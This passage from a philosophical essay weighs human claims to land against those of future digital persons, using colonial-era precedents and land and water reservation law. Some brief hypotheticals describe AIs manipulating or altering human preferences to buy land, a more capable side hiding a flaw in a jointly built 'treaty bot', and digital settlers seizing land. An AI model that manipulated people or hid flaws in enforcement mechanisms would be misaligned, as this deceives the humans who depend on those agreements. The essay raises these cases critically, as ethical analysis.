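Christian Barry, who interviewed Stilz for Public Ethics Radio, worried that her theory gives people a reason to take land, since their family could keep it if they held on until their grandchildren felt at home there. Stilz replies that the first generation of victims almost always have a right to return, and that the first settlers almost always have to leave. Even settlers with an excuse, such as the convicts whom Britain shipped to Australia, should often leave once they understand what they are part of and are able to go.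 Only descendants who have done nothing wrong acquire a right to stay.

The victims' descendants may still have claims. Stilz thinks that Israel has a special responsibility to third-generation Palestinian refugees who lack a decent place to live, because it expelled their grandparents in 1948. Israel could let them return or help them build good lives elsewhere. But she doubts that the grandchildren of Germans expelled from eastern Europe after the Second World War have a right to go back, because they have flourishing lives in Germany.

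Moore adds that people cannot reasonably build their lives around staying somewhere if they know they settled there illegally. She compares two groups in northern Cyprus after the Turkish invasion of 1974. Turkish Cypriots who had fled from the south needed somewhere to rebuild their lives, and moving them again would wrong them a second time. Settlers whom Turkey encouraged to come from the mainland have a much weaker claim to stay, although their children may in time acquire a stronger one.

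These replies assume that a new generation takes decades to grow up. Digital settlers could seize a valley in the morning and create a thousand innocent descendants by noon. If those descendants thought a thousand times faster than humans, a week in the valley would feel to them like 19 years, and they might never have known any other home.

The best answer returns to the reason innocent descendants may stay, which is that removing them would destroy their lives. If the new minds could move to other hardware together, without losing their friends or their work, the settlers should provide that hardware and give the valley back. If some of them could not move, the humans might have to share the valley with them, and the settlers would owe compensation. The settlers would still have gained something by making hostages of their descendants, but the descendants did not take the valley, just as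 copies kept running on stolen power did not steal the power.

Barry also suggested that it might be unfair for people to get a stronger claim to a place because they care about it more, for example because they built a monument to their god there. Stilz answers that landless people may have equally urgent claims, and that only projects central to someone's life count, not a mere wish to live somewhere.

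With digital persons, however, someone could manufacture the projects. Suppose a firm makes a million digital persons who long to live beside Lake Geneva. While they run in Texas, they have no more right to the lakeshore than the Serbs have to Kosovo. If the firm buys a building in Geneva and runs them there, their lives will soon depend on the place. The firm's motives do not change what they would lose by leaving, so they would have a right to stay, though not to push anyone else out.

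If a hundred other firms did the same, Stilz's occupancy right would give the people of Geneva little basis for objecting until their own lives there became unworkable. Under Moore's theory, they could limit the number of newcomers in advance, but only if they still governed Geneva when the firms arrived.

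## Does human priority repeat the claims of settlers and aristocrats?

If the people of Geneva voted to keep digital persons out before any had arrived, the firms that wanted to run them there might compare the voters to aristocrats guarding an estate. The voters might reply that they are more like the Māori watching the settlers' ships arrive. Both comparisons are tempting because people have claimed to be first, or to descend from those who were, both to oppress their neighbours and to resist oppression.

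Almost everyone now rejects the claims of colonial settlers and hereditary nobles. Human priority could resemble those claims and still be sound if the reasons for rejecting them do not apply to it.

### The first Christians to arrive

European states cared which of them reached America first, but they did not count its inhabitants. In 1496 the English king authorized the Cabots, a family of navigators, to take possession of countries "then unknown to all Christian people". Chief Justice Marshall explained the rule behind such commissions, now called the discovery doctrine, in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823). A state whose sailors found a country gained title to it against all other European states. The people already living there could stay and use the land, but they could sell it only to that state.

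The plaintiffs in the case claimed land under two grants that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had made to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. Both sides agreed that these nations rightfully possessed the land when they sold it. The plaintiffs still lost, because the exclusive right to buy the land had belonged to Britain and then passed to the United States.

Marshall did not claim that the rule was fair. He conceded that treating the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest might seem extravagant, but most American land titles depended on it. He wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny". According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the decision is still good law. It has few defenders outside the courts, and the Vatican formally repudiated the discovery doctrine in 2023.

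The doctrine based claims on being first but ignored the people who were already there. Humans would repeat this mistake if digital persons had already settled a crater on Mars and human states divided the planet according to which state had landed a probe first. Claiming land where no digital person had ever lived would not repeat it.

Digital persons could repeat the settlers' claim on Earth by agreeing among themselves that whichever company first mapped a valley where humans live had the sole right to buy it. Without competing buyers, a farmer there could not hold out for a good price. She would have to accept the company's offer or stay while data centres were built around her.

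### Calling the land empty

In Australia, colonial lawyers treated the land as terra nullius, or land belonging to no one, although people had lived there for at least 50,000 years. Justice Brennan rejected this theory in *Mabo*, in a passage reprinted by NFSA's *Recognition Of 'Native Title'*. He traced it to a ranking of peoples. In 1919 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, had said that some tribes were too low "in the scale of social organization" to have anything like property rights. Brennan discarded the scale because the theory behind it was "false in fact and unacceptable in our society", rather than asking whether the Meriam people stood higher on it than Aboriginal Australians.

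The claim that humans lived on Earth before any digital persons is at least true, whereas some settlers' claims relied on false history. South African schoolbooks under apartheid taught that white settlers and Bantu-speaking farmers had arrived at about the same time, though archaeologists have found that the farmers came more than a thousand years earlier.

The ranking is easier to repeat. A human court could decide that digital persons are only software and cannot hold land, much as the Privy Council did with tribes. Digital persons could also rank humans. Emer de Vattel, an 18th-century Swiss jurist, defended colonies in North America with an argument close to Locke's argument from waste. He thought that people who lived by hunting took up more land than they needed, and could not complain if more industrious nations settled on part of it.

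Allard-Tremblay and Coburn (2021), in *The Flying Heads of Settler Colonialism*, argue that ideas like Vattel's keep coming back after people have refuted them. (The title comes from a Wendat and Wyandot story about giants whose severed heads go on flying and causing harm.) One of their examples is the Canadian political scientist Tom Flanagan. He estimates that the Old World was about 5,000 years ahead of the New on "the path of civilization" when Europeans arrived, and he thinks this lead justified European sovereignty, which he considers inevitable in any case. Digital persons might soon claim a much larger lead over humans, so anyone who accepts Flanagan's argument should worry that it would also justify their sovereignty over us.

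### Settling by contract

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant asks whether a nation may settle in newly discovered lands near an existing people without its consent. He says it may if the settlers stay far enough away not to interfere with anyone's use of land. But if the inhabitants are herders or hunters who depend on wide open regions, the settlers need a contract, and they may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance in making it. Kant rejects the defense that colonies benefit the world by spreading civilization, because he holds that good ends do not excuse unjust means.

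Kleingeld argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* that Kant endorsed European colonialism until the early 1790s, and that his change of mind was closely related to his changing views on racial hierarchy. Some readers still call him a proto-imperialist. Flikschuh (2017) disagrees in *Kant's Nomads*, arguing that his remarks on American nomads contain a nuanced view of how settlers should treat them.

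Humans living beside a digital population would be in much the same position as Kant's herders, since they would need far more land per head than the newcomers. By his rule, digital persons could settle an empty stretch of seabed without asking anyone, but they would need a contract to settle on farmland. His condition that the contract not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance would matter a great deal, because it would rule out a contract written by a digital lawyer that no human could understand.

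Kant's rule protects herders because they depend on the land now, so it would also protect a people who had moved into the region fifty years earlier, when it was empty. It would likewise protect digital persons who depended on a site that humans wanted.

### The heirs of Adam and the Franks

Filmer's theory required Adam to have owned the world to the exclusion of his descendants, which Locke denied. Locke also argued in the *First Treatise* that even if Adam had held this title, it would be useless to any king. If it passed to a single heir, at most one king on Earth is legitimate, and nobody can tell which. If it passed to all of Adam's descendants, nobody can rule the rest by inheritance.

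Defenders of human priority have to say that all humans inherited the Earth from the first humans. This avoids the problem of finding the right heir, but it means the claim passes by descent.

Some 18th-century writers held that the French nobility descended from the Franks, who conquered Gaul in the fifth century, and the commoners from the people they conquered. The priest and pamphleteer Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès replied in *The Third Estate* (1789), named for everyone who was neither noble nor clergy. If the nobles claimed to rule by right of conquest, he was willing to go back to the year before the conquest. He argued that the commoners were now too strong to be conquered, so their resistance would succeed, and asked why they should not send the families who claimed to descend from conquerors back to the forests of Franconia. The editor's introduction to a Spanish edition, *¿Qué es el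 tercer estado?*, quotes the historian François Furet's remark that this passage sums up the whole of 1789.

Sieyès's joke refutes the nobles on their own terms, because a title that rests on force fails once the other side is stronger. But it would be dangerous as a theory of justice. He was proposing, however playfully, to expel families who had been in France for 1,300 years because of where their ancestors came from. A digital majority could also tell humans that it was stronger, but that wouldn't show that humans deserved to lose.

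Sieyès's better argument is that people get their freedom from the rights of citizens, "rights which belong to everyone", and not from privileges. This argument works for the weak as well as the strong. He also complained that the Third Estate did almost all the useful work in France and had almost no say in its government. Digital persons might one day make the same complaint.

### What the dead can leave to the living

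In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not use it up or restrict its use for ever. Like Blackstone, he thought that a man's children inherit his land only because the law lets them. Using French mortality tables, Jefferson calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that no law or public debt should bind people for longer than that.

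Madison replied that the living benefit from what the dead have built, so they may owe something in return. He also warned that if all property rights expired at once, people would fight over them each time. He seems to have been right about the fighting, but Jefferson's principle is still hard to reconcile with a permanent human title, because such a title would let people who died in 2100 decide what both humans and digital persons may do in 2500.

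Thomas Paine put the point about latecomers more directly in *Rights of Man* (1791), where he wrote of each newborn child that "The world is as new to him as it was to the first man". In *Agrarian Justice* (1797) he applied this idea to land. He argued that uncultivated soil belonged to everyone, because no human made the Earth and God issued no deeds to it. People who farmed the land owned their improvements, but they owed everyone else rent for the ground. Paine proposed to collect this rent through a tax on inheritances, and to pay each person £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. He insisted that the payments were a right, not charity.

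Paine's plan rejects a first taker's absolute title without evicting anybody. Humans could keep their farms and houses as long as they paid digital persons for the ground. Each payment would be small because so many people would share the rent. If the world's ground rent were $8 trillion a year, 8 billion humans and 792 billion digital persons would each receive $10. A digital person might be able to live on that for some time, but a human could not.

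The political theorist Joseph Carens extended the criticism of inherited status to nationality in a 1987 article on open borders. He called citizenship in a rich democracy "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege", because people acquire it by birth, without earning it, and live much better as a result. Carens was writing about human migrants, but his description would also fit an inherited right to live in a human-only territory.

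But a feudal lord had power over the serfs on his land, while Norwegians do not govern the people they refuse to admit. If humans kept a territory to themselves and digital persons had good places to live elsewhere, this would be more like a national border. If digital persons lived in the territory, did most of the work and could not vote, it would be more like a manor.

### Fiji

Political scientists use the phrase "sons of the soil" for movements that demand precedence for a region's native people over migrants and their descendants. Fiji is a useful case because nobody conquered its native people the way settlers conquered Australia's. Its British rulers brought roughly 60,000 labourers from India between 1879 and 1916, mostly to grow sugar cane. Many stayed, and by the 1940s their community outnumbered indigenous Fijians. Indigenous Fijians still held most of the land because colonial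 law had stopped them from selling it.

In 1987 Fiji's voters elected a government led by an indigenous Fijian but supported mostly by Indo-Fijians. Sitiveni Rabuka, an army officer, overthrew the government a month later. The 1990 constitution reserved the office of prime minister and more than half the seats in the lower house for indigenous Fijians. Tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians emigrated, and their share of the population fell from nearly half in 1986 to 37% in 2007.

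Indigenous Fijians had reason to be afraid, because they knew that Māori and Hawaiians had become minorities in their own islands and lost most of their land. But the Indo-Fijians had not taken land from them. Their ancestors had come as labourers because a colonial government wanted workers, and by 1987 most Indo-Fijians had never lived anywhere else. Fiji's 2013 constitution abolished the ethnic seats and calls every citizen a Fijian, while protecting indigenous land. In 2023 Rabuka, by then an elected prime minister, apologized for the 1987 coup.

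The sociologist Nandita Sharma thinks all politics based on being native, including that of indigenous peoples, puts natives above migrants. Allard-Tremblay and Coburn reply that this lumps indigenous peoples together with white nationalists and ignores indigenous ideas of nationhood that rest on responsibilities to the land. Sharma's criticism seems right about Fiji's 1990 constitution, which took power away from people whose families had lived there for generations. It is much less convincing against a people who want to recover a valley or look after a river, since they can usually do so without ruling over their neighbours.

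### Testing human priority

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any claim to come first. The table gives rough answers for three of the cases.

| Question | Discovery doctrine | French nobility | Fiji in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the holders displace the people they shut out? | Yes | Their ancestors did, by their own account | No |
| Were those people native to the place? | Yes | Yes | By then, mostly |
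| Did the status pass by birth? | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Could outsiders qualify? | Hardly ever | Rich commoners could buy offices that made them noble | No |
| Did the holders keep more than they needed? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Who decided? | The conquerors' courts | Mostly the king and the privileged | Leaders installed after a coup |

Humans displaced no digital persons when they settled the Earth, because there were none. This is the clearest difference between humans and colonial settlers, and it matters a lot. But a group that acquired its land peacefully can still treat its neighbours badly. Indigenous Fijians had not displaced the labourers' families, yet the 1990 constitution was unfair to those families.

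Many of the people whom human priority would shut out would be natives. A digital person who came into existence in Osaka has no other country to be sent back to. Human states have treated native-born people as outsiders before. Until 2000, a child born in Hamburg to Turkish parents was legally a foreigner, even though Germany had invited many of those parents to come and work. A human territory that had never hosted digital persons would have a stronger case for excluding them than one that employed them for thirty years and then asked them to leave.

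Human priority would also have to pass by birth. If a digital person comes into existence in 2100 and a human in 2150, the digital person was here first. The human can only say that her ancestors were here earlier, which is the kind of claim nobles made. Few of us think that inheriting a house makes someone an aristocrat, but a house passes to a particular heir because its owner left it to her. Human priority would give every human baby, even one whose parents owned nothing, a better claim than every digital person.

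Basing priority on descent may also give strange results. An emulation is software that reproduces how a particular person's brain works. Suppose an engineer emulates a woman who has lived in Lyon for sixty years, and her great-niece is born there the following week. If priority passes by birth, the baby has it and the emulation may not, even though the emulation remembers those sixty years in Lyon. If priority passes to whoever continues a human life, the emulation has it, and so might each of the million copies she could make of herself.

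Whether outsiders can ever qualify depends on the reason for the rule. If the rule favours humans because of their species, no digital person could qualify, and human priority would be more closed than the French nobility. Shulman and Bostrom consider a principle that allows people to favour those who are closely integrated into their communities over strangers. They point out that this would include digital minds who work as advisers, administrators or personal assistants. A human might have closer ties to them than to people on the other side of the world.

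Whether humans would be keeping more than they need depends on what they claim. A family that keeps its home and enough to eat is not claiming an aristocrat's privileges. A permanent share of all resources is harder to defend, though that share could be small. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of everything and humans get 0.01%. If 8 billion humans lived alongside 80 trillion digital persons, 0.01% would be almost exactly an equal share. If there were only 792 billion digital persons, it would be a hundredth of an equal share, which would hardly be a privilege.

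Bostrom and Shulman also see a plausible but weaker case for letting existing humanity control about 10% of all accessible resources. If there were 80 trillion digital persons, each human would have about 1,100 times as much as each digital person. That looks much more like an aristocracy, unless humans needed the difference to live.

Both proposals assume that most of the wealth comes from space. On Earth alone, 0.01% of the land would be far too little for humans to live on.

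Humans currently write all the laws, so they would be judging their own claim, as Marshall's court did. They probably cannot avoid this at first, because no digital persons exist to serve as judges. They could still check their reasoning by asking whether they would accept it if the newcomers were human.

### If the newcomers were flesh and blood

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a check of this kind. They ask us to imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the baby's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, governments would also have to stop them from winning elections by creating voters, perhaps by making the copies share a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that similar limits on digital minds could be fair.

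All of these rules restrict the person who makes the newcomers. A baby from the machine, like any other baby, would have as strong a claim to food and a place to live as her neighbours do. So the comparison gives humans good grounds to limit how fast digital persons multiply, but much weaker grounds to give their claims less weight once they exist.

This check rests on two principles, which Shulman and Bostrom call the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination and the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination. Under these principles, two minds that are otherwise alike have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They allow for possible exceptions. For example, some philosophers think that a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as a human baby's might. Shulman and Bostrom also think that practical reasons can justify treating equals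 differently. If someone illegally made a billion copies of a digital mind, a government might limit the copies' political power so that nobody had a reason to do it again.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the substrate principle is weaker than its name suggests, because someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. The objection is correct, but it doesn't support a prior human claim over digital persons, because we have assumed that they are conscious.

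The two principles are compatible with human priority as a claim about entitlements, but they make it harder to defend by appeal to birth. A defender would have to explain why two persons who are alike in every other respect should have different claims to the Earth because one came from a womb and the other from a computer.

Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that loyalty to one's species is not like racism. He imagines wise and well-meaning aliens who arrive to run the Earth for everyone's good, and thinks a human could reasonably ask which side her neighbours were on. This seems a fair reply if the aliens want to push us out, but it is a much worse reason to refuse a digital neighbour a place to live. Such loyalty does not depend on who arrived first, and digital persons could be loyal to each other too.

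### Who would be the settlers?

Digital persons could still come to behave like colonists. They might be richer and more productive than humans, and they might say that humans were wasting good land. They would not need to attack anyone to get it. Marshall described how the game fled deeper into the forest as the white population advanced, and the Indians followed it. The government then granted the land to others, on the ground that its old inhabitants no longer occupied it. Similarly, digital persons could buy up the farms around a human town for data centres. If the shops and clinics then closed and the residents moved away, a digital judge might record that they had left of their own accord.

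At first, however, digital persons would probably have more in common with the labourers in Fiji. Like the labourers, they would have had no say in being brought in to work for someone else's profit. The nearest equivalent to the colonial government would be the human company that made them. A policy that punished digital persons for their numbers would be like blaming the labourers and leaving the sugar company alone.

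### Minorities that deserve protection

Being a small minority would not distinguish humans from aristocrats, though humans could argue that they would also be weak. Sieyès estimated that there were about 200,000 nobles and clergy in a population of at least 25 million, or less than 1%. Humans would be 1% of the population if they lived alongside 792 billion digital persons.

Human weakness is a better reason to distinguish human priority from aristocratic privilege. French nobles had offices, tax exemptions and influence at court, while humans in a digital world might control nothing important. But nobles became vulnerable too when the Revolution turned violent, and they then had a strong claim to protection from the guillotine, though not to the return of their tax exemptions. Likewise, humans could be entitled to protection from starvation and eviction without being entitled to a larger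 say than anyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom think it might be acceptable to design digital minds to support some human privileges. They point out that most people accept the cost of protecting "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family", though these examples support very different conclusions.

The post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a government could pay humans a higher basic income than digital persons because humans need more, and that this would be no more discriminatory than disability benefits, which exist for the same reason. This is convincing, and it means that much of what humans want would not be a privilege. It also means that the higher payment should go to anyone with the same need, including a digital person who could run only on rare and expensive hardware.

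The elderly have needs of this kind too, but people also support them because nearly everyone expects to be old one day. A young worker who pays for pensions can expect to draw one. Digital persons could not expect to become human, so they would have less reason to see human pensions as a fair exchange. But they might expect to become obsolete, and a rule protecting everyone whom newer workers had overtaken would cover both humans and obsolete digital persons.

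People protect white rhinos partly because they would hate to lose them. Digital persons might similarly protect humans because they found them interesting or felt grateful to them. But rangers decide where rhinos live and when they breed, and few humans would be happy living under that kind of control.

The Royal Family is the only one of the four examples that involves hereditary privilege. Britain seems to tolerate it mainly because it has very little political power and the government's grant of £86 million in 2024–25 cost each resident only a little over £1. Parliament could abolish it. Human privileges that were equally cheap and harmless might be tolerable too. But Shulman and Bostrom want protections for humans that could last indefinitely, however outnumbered humans became, and a privilege that nobody can revoke is much closer to what Sieyès attacked.

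### Consent by design

Shulman and Bostrom add that human privileges would be easier to defend if digital minds endorsed them, which engineers might be able to ensure. They suggest, for example, creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and would design their successors to want the same. Engineers could presumably build in the contentment that aristocrats could only hope priests would teach to peasants.

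Most people would be uneasy about parents who altered their children's genes to make them respectful. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ from children in two ways. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and they might be able to build one without hidden wishes that conflict with those preferences. These are good points, but they do not show that programmers may choose whatever suits them. Having to choose some preferences is not a reason to choose obedience. And a mind that is content to obey may still be getting less than it is owed, as a happy serf may be.

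In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even ones as capable as a human adult. One reason is that AIs can be copied. Suppose that one digital worker in a thousand is willing to work for half pay. Employers would copy her, and soon almost every worker would be one of her copies. A million people would seem to have consented, though only one made the decision. Bostrom and Shulman also say that we should avoid creating minds who are likely to be miserable, even if they would approve of having been created.

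*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* doubts that words like "consent" and "caste" fit these cases. Humans evolved to resent having a master, but whoever designs a mind decides what it will resent. The post imagines a campaign that trains AIs to argue for a candidate online. After he loses, they go on posting, and being silenced might feel to them like suffocating. They consented to the work and want above all to continue it. Their makers' mistake was to give them a desire that nobody else wants satisfied. If the post is right, makers who choose a mind's desires are more responsible for how its life goes.

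It seems to matter whether a designer changes what a digital person wants or what she thinks she is owed. If she would rather live on the Moon than in the Alps, nobody cheats her by keeping the Alps, and giving digital persons such preferences would be a good way to reduce conflict over land. It is different if she would like to live in the Alps but believes she does not deserve to because she is digital. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that if we create AIs with the moral status of persons, we should not design them to undervalue themselves in this way.

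If digital persons are designed to consent to an arrangement, their consent can make it more stable, but it adds little to the case that the arrangement is fair. Better evidence would come from digital persons whose makers had no stake in whether they consented. Emulations of humans might be especially good judges, since they would have both ordinary human desires and the needs of a digital person.

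Humans have their own reasons to want a strict standard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and that future technology could directly alter what humans want. If digital persons persuaded or altered Switzerland's residents to want to sell the country, and then bought it, the residents' agreement would count for as little as that of workers built to accept half pay.

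## Which reservations of land and resources could these grounds support?

Voters in Switzerland might fear that digital buyers would one day persuade their grandchildren to sell the country. They could try to prevent this with a reservation, which is land or resources that the law sets aside for one group and closes to others. Governments have made many reservations for particular groups of humans, and courts have had to decide whether some of them wronged the people they excluded.

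### Land that outsiders may not buy

In the Northern Mariana Islands, a US commonwealth in the western Pacific, only people of Northern Marianas descent may own land or lease it for long periods. The United States ran the islands for the United Nations after the Second World War. In 1975 the islanders' representatives agreed to a permanent union with the United States, and the land restriction was one of their conditions.

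In 1978 a company called Philippine Goods leased a plot there for 30 years with an option for 20 more, although outsiders could lease land for at most 40. Concepcion Wabol, who had approved the lease and later became the plot's sole owner, sued to cancel it. The company, which had already built on the land, argued that limiting leases by ancestry violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

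Wabol won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. *Wabol v. Villacrusis* (1992), which amended a 1990 decision, held that only the most basic constitutional rights apply automatically in such a territory, and that an equal right to buy land is not one of them. Judge Poole wrote that land was the islanders' only significant asset, that it held their families together, and that richer outsiders could easily exploit them. He also thought the islands would not have joined the United States without the restriction.

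The ruling helps a defender of human reservations less than it seems to, because the judges did not hold that the restriction treated outsiders fairly. The company accepted the restriction's aims but complained that it was too blunt, and the judges said this complaint would have "substantial force" if the equal protection clause applied. A similar rule favoring humans in Oregon would have to pass the equal protection test that the islands' restriction avoided.

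The Northern Mariana Islands once let only people of Northern Marianas descent vote on changes to the rule that reserves land ownership for them. In *Davis, Jr. v. Commonwealth Election Commission* (2016), the Ninth Circuit struck this down as a racial restriction on voting, and it later applied the same reasoning in *Davis v. Guam* to a vote on Guam's political future. So outsiders still cannot buy the land, but those who vote there can help abolish the rule. If digital voters outnumbered humans a hundred to one, they could abolish a reservation on these terms whenever they wanted.

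Some landowners also find the rule costly, because having fewer possible buyers presumably lowers prices. The limit on leases has already risen from 40 years to 55, and Marianas Variety's *Legislative initiative to extend land lease terms to 99 years* describes a proposal to raise it again if voters agree. Aldan's *A reminder for all CNMI leaders* defends the restriction as the work of grandparents who had watched outsiders take and militarize land. Humans who closed a territory to digital buyers could expect the same quarrel between neighbours who wanted to sell and those who did not.

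The restriction does not depend on having been first, because it protects both the Chamorros and the Carolinians. The Chamorros' ancestors arrived more than 3,000 years ago, but the Carolinians settled on Saipan in the early 19th century, long after Spain had colonised the islands.

Åland, a Finnish archipelago with about 30,000 mostly Swedish-speaking people, has a similar rule that newcomers can satisfy. After Finland became independent, the islanders asked to join Sweden. The League of Nations gave the islands to Finland in 1921 on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language and their hold on the land. A person generally needs a "right of domicile" to buy land there or vote for the islands' parliament. Children get it from their parents, and newcomers can get it after five years if they are Finnish citizens and know enough Swedish. Islanders who live outside Åland for more than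 five years lose it. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the other members accepted the restriction in a protocol to the treaty.

### Water for people not yet born

In 1888 the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine peoples gave up most of their land in northern Montana and kept the Fort Belknap reservation, beside the Milk River. Farmers upstream, including Henry Winters, later diverted so much of the river that too little reached the reservation. They pointed out that the agreement did not mention water, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Winters v. United States* (1908). The reservation was dry, and Justice McKenna did not believe that its people had agreed to live there while giving up the water that made it habitable. The reservation's water right dated from 1888, so it took priority over the farmers' later claims.

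A right like Fort Belknap's covers future needs and, unlike the ordinary water rights described earlier, does not lapse if unused. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court measured the rights of five tribes on the lower Colorado River by how much of their land they could practicably irrigate, which came to about 900,000 acre-feet a year. The amount did not depend on how many people lived there at the time. Humans would do better with such a right than with simple seniority, because people born long after digital persons arrived could still draw on it.

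Being first did matter in one later case. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the Klamath Tribes in Oregon had a water right dating from time immemorial, but only to as much water as their traditional hunting and fishing needed.

Tribes have often had trouble turning these rights into actual water. Montana approved a settlement of Fort Belknap's claims in 2001, but Congress had still not approved it twenty years later. Tribes had even less success keeping their reserved land. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into family plots and opening the "surplus" to settlers, and owners later sold many of the plots. Tribal land fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, objected that this broke a treaty, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress had the power to break such treaties.

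### California's farms

California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland. Its main target was Japanese farmers, though it did not name them. They were ineligible because federal law let only white people and people of African descent naturalize. Many put land in the names of their American-born children, so in 1920 voters barred the parents from acting as guardians of such land.

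The US Supreme Court upheld California's Alien Land Law in 1923. In 1948 it ruled for Fred Oyama, an American citizen whose father had bought land for him, but left the rest of the law standing. The California Supreme Court struck the law down as racially discriminatory in 1952, in a case that Sei Fujii, a newspaper publisher, had brought over a lot in Los Angeles.

Judges upheld California's alien land law for decades, so their rulings are a poor guide to why it was wrong. A better explanation is that white Californians did not need the protection. Japanese farmers owned or leased less than 2% of the state's farmland in 1920, and no community was about to disappear. The law shut out people who already lived in California, and neighbouring states passed similar laws, but someone who cannot buy a plot on Saipan can usually buy one at home. California also imposed its law on people who had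 no vote, whereas the League of Nations' settlement for Åland and the Northern Marianas' union with the United States were negotiated.

The Northern Marianas rule has the same fault as California's, that an outsider can hardly ever qualify. Descent means at least one quarter Chamorro or Carolinian ancestry, or adoption before 18 by someone with that ancestry. I think the islanders' vulnerability justifies the restriction anyway, but Åland shows that people can protect a place without closing the group to outsiders.

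At first, a human reservation would look more like California's, because humans would be the majority and would be restricting a few workers made by human companies. If digital persons later owned most of the world's wealth, the same reservation would look more like the one on Saipan, so a law that was unjust in 2050 could be justified in 2100.

### Homes and the means of life

The easiest reservation to defend would guarantee every human a home and enough food, water and power to live. It rests on need and Stilz's occupancy right, so it would cover tenants as well as owners. Like the water right at Fort Belknap, it could give humans priority for an amount based on their needs, and they would not lose that priority by using less.

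The guarantee would probably have to be in kind, because a pension of $2,000 a month would buy less and less if digital bidders drove up the price of wheat and electricity. A government would also have to decide whether people could sell what it guaranteed them. Some would end up with nothing if sales were allowed, but a ban would prevent people from ever borrowing against their homes. Many American states compromise on ordinary houses by letting the owner sell but barring most creditors from forcing a sale.

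This reservation could be large. Farms use about 48 million square kilometres, nearly a third of the world's land. Two thirds of that is pasture, and cropland covers the remaining 16 million or so, which is 11% of the world's land. If cropland alone could supply an adequate diet, a right to what people now eat would reserve almost three times as much land as a right to an adequate diet. The narrower right would still reserve some pasture, because herders have built their lives on it.

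The strongest objection is that the same land could keep many more digital persons alive. Suppose a field feeds one human, but solar panels on it could run a hundred digital persons who will otherwise stop running. It is hard to argue that one life should outweigh a hundred equal ones. Humans can blame whoever created the hundred, but that does not cancel the hundred's claims, just as a creator's bankruptcy does not. A government could avoid the choice only by limiting copying in advance, and Bostrom and Shulman think any universal safety net would soon require such limits.

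The same grounds would also cover a destitute digital person, so humans would have priority only where they need more.

### Closed territory

Some humans would want more than secure homes, perhaps a country where no digital person lives. The best ground for this is Moore's view that a people may control the place where it lives and governs itself. Iceland, for example, could decide not to host digital persons, and they would have little to complain about if they had good places to run elsewhere.

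The precedents in Åland and the Northern Marianas do not go this far. Both restrict who owns land but let outsiders live there, and around 2000 more than half the residents of the Marianas were foreign citizens. A closer example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants drive away visitors and might die of common diseases. India forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 reserved districts for each race, and the government used it to evict hundreds of thousands of people. Those people already lived in the districts that were closed to them, whereas no outsiders had ever lived among the Sentinelese.

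This kind of reservation would therefore be easiest to justify in a place that had never hosted digital persons. It would cover the territory of each people that chose it.

Closing the whole Earth to digital persons would be much harder to justify. Humanity does not govern itself as one people, and if the Japanese wanted digital neighbours, a worldwide ban based on self-determination would override their choice. The best argument for the ban is again that digital persons may not need the Earth. The planet catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so they could give it up and still have almost all the energy in the solar system.

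But digital persons who already lived on Earth would have to leave, and some, like the village teacher, would lose the lives they had built there. They would also need hardware off Earth to run on. If humans closed the Earth before anyone had built that hardware, the digital persons would die.

Humans might also regret agreeing to keep the Earth and give away everything else. Bostrom and Shulman expect a society with access to the resources of space to grow until it is far larger than any society without them, and the smaller society would be powerless in a conflict. Humans would then depend on neighbours millions of times richer than they were.

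Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently, could help in such cases. If the two sides built one together, the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose that the less capable side design the bot and the more capable side inspect it. Humans, as the less capable side, would then have to design the bot, and they might not be able to make one that could enforce the agreement.

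### Who could give away space

Humans cannot currently give outer space to digital persons, because they do not own it. More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation ...". A country therefore cannot gain title to a place by occupying it first. If a Chinese crew built the first base on Mars, China would not own the ground beneath it.

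Companies cannot avoid the rule by claiming land for themselves. According to The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"*, states must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, so a company's claim would count as a claim by its state. The state that registers a spacecraft also keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, wherever they go. The treaty's drafters had astronauts in mind, but a digital person running on hardware registered by Luxembourg would presumably remain under Luxembourg's law on Mars. If that law regarded her as equipment, the company that owned the hardware would own her there too. Reserving space for digital persons would therefore mean very little until humans changed the law.

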